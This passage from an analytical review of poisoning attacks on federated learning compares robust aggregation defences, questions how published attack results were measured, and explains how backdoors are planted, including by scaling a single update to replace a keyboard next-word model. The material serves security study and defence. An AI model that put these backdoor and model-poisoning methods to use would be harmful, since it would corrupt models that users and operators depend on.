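attack impact = best accuracy in any round without the attack − best accuracy in any round with it

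### Results with robust aggregation rules

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested three rules designed to resist malicious clients: the trimmed mean, norm bounding and Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum applies Krum repeatedly to choose several updates, then averages them. In norm bounding, the server limits the length of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) to a maximum τ. If an update has length 5τ, the server divides every number in it by five. In a round of 50 clients, one client can then contribute at most τ/50 to the average.

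At the practical shares, no attack had an impact of more than about one point on any of the three datasets under any of these rules. The impact also generally stayed below one point when 1% of clients were malicious.

The result at 1% is more informative than the result at 0.01%. In the FEMNIST experiment, the server collects 25,000 updates over 500 rounds. At a share of 0.01%, we would expect only two or three of them to be malicious, so almost any rule that prevents a single update from ruining the model would do well. At 1%, we would expect about 250 malicious updates, with at least one in about 40% of rounds.

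Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested whether a slow attack could succeed over 5,000 rounds. They used the strongest model-poisoning attack against each aggregation rule and a malicious share of 0.1%, ten times their practical limit for such attacks. With 25 to 50 clients per round, that would be about 125 to 250 malicious updates in total. Accuracy continued to rise under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. Under norm bounding it fell by less than five points, which might still matter to a commercial service.

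A defence can lower accuracy more than the attack it prevents would. The next table shows the accuracy measured on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients and no attacker.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum loses almost 40 points even without an attack. Even the median loses 2.4 points, more than the attacks achieved against norm bounding at practical shares. An operator who adopts a rule because it tolerates almost half of clients being malicious may therefore end up with a worse model than one who prepares for 0.1% of clients being malicious.

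The trimmed mean may perform better in these tests than it would in practice. As Shejwalkar and colleagues describe it, the server discards as many values at each end as there are malicious clients in the round, a number that a real server would have to guess. Norm bounding doesn't need this number, and it remained effective even though the attacker knew the norm limit and scaled the malicious updates to match it exactly.

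The server can't enforce norm bounding directly if it uses encryption that reveals only the sum of the updates, because it can't measure each update's length. The phones could shrink their updates before encrypting them, but a model poisoner could skip that step. The operator would then need a cryptographic proof that each encrypted update is within the limit.

### Plain averaging: a loss of two points or ten?

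The results for plain averaging are harder to interpret because Shejwalkar and colleagues report two incompatible sets of numbers for FEMNIST, both in the version accepted for the IEEE symposium.

| Dataset and part of the paper | No attack | Data poisoning at 0.1% | Model poisoning at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, introduction | 83.4% | 81.4% (loss of 2.0 points) | 73.4% (loss of 10.0 points) |
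| FEMNIST, results section | 82.3% | loss of about 5 points | loss of about 2 points |
| CIFAR10, introduction | 86.6% | 85.1% (loss of 1.5 points) | 82.9% (loss of 3.7 points) |
| Purchase, introduction | 85.4% | 85.3% (loss of 0.1 points) | 76.4% (loss of 9.0 points) |

The two FEMNIST rows differ on which attack is worse. They also give different values for the accuracy without an attack and the loss from data poisoning, so a misprint in one number wouldn't explain the discrepancy. For Purchase, the no-attack accuracy is 85.4% in the introduction but 81.2% in the appendix. The passages probably describe different sets of runs.

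Losses from model poisoning could vary widely by chance alone. If only two or three malicious updates are likely in a run, their timing matters a great deal. There is also about an 8% chance that the server never selects an attacker in 500 rounds of 50 clients, and the attack then has no effect.

The two-point and ten-point figures both depend on how attack impact is defined, so neither is a good estimate of the effect on a large service.

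### What the best round conceals

A model poisoner facing plain averaging has no reason to limit the size of an update. Shejwalkar and colleagues let the attacker multiply an update by a very large number, such as 10²⁰, and note that one such update completely corrupts the model and prevents any further learning.

Attack impact, however, uses the model's best accuracy in any round, including rounds before the server first selects an attacker. Suppose the FEMNIST model reaches 80% accuracy by round 138, then the server selects its first attacker in round 139 and accuracy falls permanently to 1.6%, the rate for random guessing among 62 classes. Accuracy without an attack is 82.4%, so the attack impact is only 2.4 points, even though the final model is about 81 points less accurate than it would have been.

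For this attack, the measure therefore mainly reflects how far training had progressed before the server first selected a malicious client, so a small impact may only mean that this selection happened late.

The next table shows how the timing depends on the size of the round, assuming malicious clients fill 0.01% of the places. The last column gives the round by which there is at least an even chance that an attacker has appeared.

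| Training run | Clients per round | Rounds | Expected malicious updates | Attacker has probably appeared by round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST experiment | 50 | 500 | 2.5 | 139 |
| CIFAR10 experiment | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 278 |
| Purchase experiment | 25 | 500 | 1.25 | 278 |
| Gboard's early next-word model | 500 | 3,000 | 150 | 14 |
| Gboard's Japanese model | 6,500 | 3,000 | 1,950 | 2 |

In the experiments, the model often trained for more than a hundred rounds before the first attack. With Gboard's later round size, it would probably train for only one round. If the server used plain averaging with no limit on updates, the best accuracy before the attack would be close to that of an untrained model.

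Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to most attacks. They report model poisoning against plain averaging as an exception, because larger rounds are more likely to include an attacker. They still conclude that production systems with plain averaging reach high accuracy despite untargeted attacks. This conclusion doesn't follow for model poisoning, because their experiments used 25 or 50 clients per round and they put the number in production at up to 5,000.

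Using the best round is defensible because an operator who regularly tests the model would notice a sudden collapse and return to an earlier version. It could then continue training with other clients. With 6,500 clients per round and a malicious share of 0.01%, about 48% of rounds would include an attacker. The operator would need almost twice as many rounds to finish training, but the attack would not destroy the model.

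An operator who does this is no longer relying only on plain averaging. The attacker would also have to send smaller updates to avoid triggering the check, which would make the situation closer to norm bounding. Limiting the size of each update from the start would be simpler.

Later papers use measures that would reveal a late collapse. Mouri and colleagues average accuracy over the last 10% of rounds, with and without the attack, and Chen and colleagues also use the last 10%. In the FEMNIST illustration, averaging this way would give a loss of about 81 points instead of 2.4.

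### How can 0.01% of 1,000 clients be malicious?

A malicious share of 0.01% would be a tenth of a client in the CIFAR10 experiment, which has 1,000 clients, and half a client in the Purchase experiment. Only FEMNIST has enough clients to closely match that share, since three of its 34,000 clients make up 0.009%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues don't explain how they tested 0.01% on the smaller populations. They may have rounded up to one malicious client, which would make the real share 0.1% for CIFAR10 and 0.02% for Purchase. Or they may have treated each place in a round as malicious with probability 0.01%, without fixing which clients were malicious.

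The reported loss on CIFAR10 fits the second explanation better. If one of the 1,000 clients were malicious, the server would select it about 25 times in 1,000 rounds, and first select it after about 40 rounds on average. At that point, a model that trains for 1,000 rounds would probably still be far below its best accuracy, but the reported loss is only 3.7 points. If each place had a 0.01% chance of being malicious, the attacker would typically appear much later.

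The second method is a valid way to simulate how often attackers appear in a larger population but, like any small simulation, it exaggerates each attacker's weight in a round. This hardly matters if the attacker can send an update of any size, but under norm bounding it makes the simulated attacker stronger in each round than a real one would be.

### Data poisoning and very large datasets

A data poisoner can't multiply his update by an arbitrary number, so plain averaging is safer against him. Shejwalkar and colleagues produced the five-point loss on FEMNIST by giving each malicious client 20,000 poisoned examples. That is about 1,000 times the average for an honest client, and their own practical limit is 100 times.

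Within that limit, they call the effect on plain averaging negligible even when 10% of clients are malicious, but elsewhere they say that the losses depend on the dataset and may not be trivial. They also report negligible losses on FEMNIST with 1,000 times the average amount of data and up to 1% of clients malicious, which is hard to reconcile with a five-point loss at 0.1%. The evidence supports the conclusion that data poisoning has a small effect at realistic shares, but it doesn't support a precise number.

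One simple recommended defence is to cap how many examples each client may use. If the server can't see the data, the phone's own software would have to enforce the cap. Enforcement on the phone is enough against a data poisoner, who leaves the training program unchanged.

Such a cap would matter more under the weighted average in Google's early keyboard system. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the server can't see how much data a client has, which suggests they gave every update equal weight. Their results may therefore understate the damage from a phone that holds 100 times the usual amount of text.

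### What happens at 5% to 20%?

Attacks do far more damage at the higher shares common in research. Mouri and colleagues tested *XFED*, an attack in which the malicious clients don't communicate with each other, on the Purchase data with 20% of clients malicious. The paper's results table lists 10,000 clients, but its main text describes cross-device simulations with 50,000 clients and 500 per round. The losses below are for the stronger of the attack's two versions.

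| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without an attack | Loss with 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 75.1% | 70.7 points |
| Trimmed mean | 74.0% | 61.0 points |
| Median | 72.4% | 44.7 points |
| Multi-Krum | 74.8% | 40.2 points |
| FLTrust | 74.2% | 2.9 points |

In the FLTrust defence, the server computes its own update from a small set of trusted examples, 100 in these tests, and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. It worked well here, but the model's accuracy depends on how well the trusted examples represent the users' data. On the Purchase data, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the trusted examples over-represented some classes.

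Mouri and colleagues use their results to dispute the claim that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. They are right to doubt it, but their attack used 20% of clients and the claim is about shares of 0.1% or 0.01%, so their results don't refute it. The stronger objection is that a single extreme update can ruin a plain average, however few clients are compromised, if the server selects one of them.

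They also varied the malicious share from 1% to 30% on a dataset of handwritten digits. At 5%, their attack defeated five of the defences they tested. All 100 simulated clients took part in every round, so at 5% there were always five malicious clients present, unlike in a large cross-device system.

Mozaffari and colleagues give an example in which an attack appears to do serious damage with relatively few compromised clients. With 10% of clients compromised and the median as the aggregation rule, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell to 33.10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 84.2% with the same rule and no attack, although their set-up may have differed in other ways.

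Mozaffari and colleagues put the cost of this attack at $10,000, which buys 100 clients at their assumed price of $100 each. That is 10% of a population of 1,000 but only 0.0001% of a population of 100 million. The experiment therefore shows a realistic threat to a small app but not to Gboard.

### Why backdoors may need fewer clients

An untargeted attacker has to outweigh the honest clients' updates on every kind of input. If the attacker pushes the model toward mislabelling ordinary photographs, honest updates push it back because the other clients have ordinary photographs too.

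A backdoor can avoid most of this opposition. Suppose an attacker wants a keyboard to suggest a product after an invented phrase. Honest users never type the phrase, so their phones have no examples that would directly correct the suggestion. The same advantage appears in the calculation by Hardt and colleagues, where a group needed fewer members when its signal was rarer.

Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor even when the server uses advanced defences, while a similar untargeted attack hardly affects an unprotected model. Their finding that norm bounding is sufficient therefore applies to untargeted attacks, and extending it to backdoors would require separate evidence.

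#### Scaling up one update

Against plain averaging, an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in one round. He first trains a copy of the model that contains the backdoor. If there are n clients with equal weight and the honest updates are close to zero, he sends

n · (backdoored model − current model)

The server averages updates by dividing their sum by n, the number of clients in the round, so an attacker with one client multiplies his update by n to cancel the division. In a round of 500 clients, his update has to be 500 times as large as the change he wants. The shared model then becomes approximately his backdoored model. The method works best late in training, because honest updates are small by then.

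*How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of scaling, and its backdoor in a next-word model worked more than 90% of the time, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues. In an earlier experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), a single malicious client made the model misclassify one chosen example every time. Both attacks targeted plain averaging.

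Norm bounding, which limits the size of each client's update, makes the scaling method much harder. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) investigated it as a defence. Suppose the limit is τ and the backdoored model is a distance τ from the current one. When the server averages 500 updates in a round, one malicious update makes at most 1/500 of the required change. The attacker would therefore need about 500 malicious updates, even if honest clients never reversed any of the change. At a malicious share of 0.01%, 3,000 such rounds would include an average of 150. A backdoor that requires a smaller change to the model could still succeed.

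In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) looked for such backdoors. They used both data poisoning and model poisoning to target unusual inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. A data poisoner doesn't need to break into the training software, so he might control a larger share of clients than a model poisoner.

#### Backdoors at 1% to 10%

Chen and colleagues recently tested backdoors in a simulation that drew ten of 100 clients at random each round. They made 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of the clients malicious, and the server used plain averaging. They tested up to six attacks on six datasets of images, text and tables, and measured how often each backdoor worked during the last 10% of rounds.

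Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets in the "ideal" condition, where clients generally had similar data, equally powerful devices and reliable connections. Results were much less consistent in the "practical" condition, where clients differed in all three respects.

On CIFAR10 and two text datasets, several backdoors still worked well. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, the attack based on unusual inputs worked at every share tested, including 1%, while three other attacks had much lower success rates. Adding malicious clients didn't always make an attack more successful. On the Purchase data, one attack reached a high success rate at one share and did worse at others, and the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the share where the backdoor worked best, which an operator would probably notice.

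One of the weak attacks was the scaling method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. But Chen and colleagues excluded scaling from their practical setting because it can visibly reduce ordinary accuracy. If they also excluded it from this attack, they removed the step that makes the attack powerful, so the poor result doesn't show that plain averaging can withstand the attack with scaling.

Even their lowest share, 1%, probably gives the attacker far more influence than he would have in a large production system. On average, he supplies 100 times the fraction of updates that an attacker with a malicious share of 0.01% would.

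The success of the unusual-input attack at 1% therefore makes a similar attack at 0.1% or 0.01% conceivable, but doesn't show that it would work. The outcome would depend on how rarely honest users encounter the chosen input, how much the model has to change and how long the attacker can keep contributing. A backdoor may also fade after the attacker stops contributing. Neurotoxin, one of the attacks that Chen and colleagues tested, is designed to prevent this by changing parts of the model that later training is unlikely to alter.
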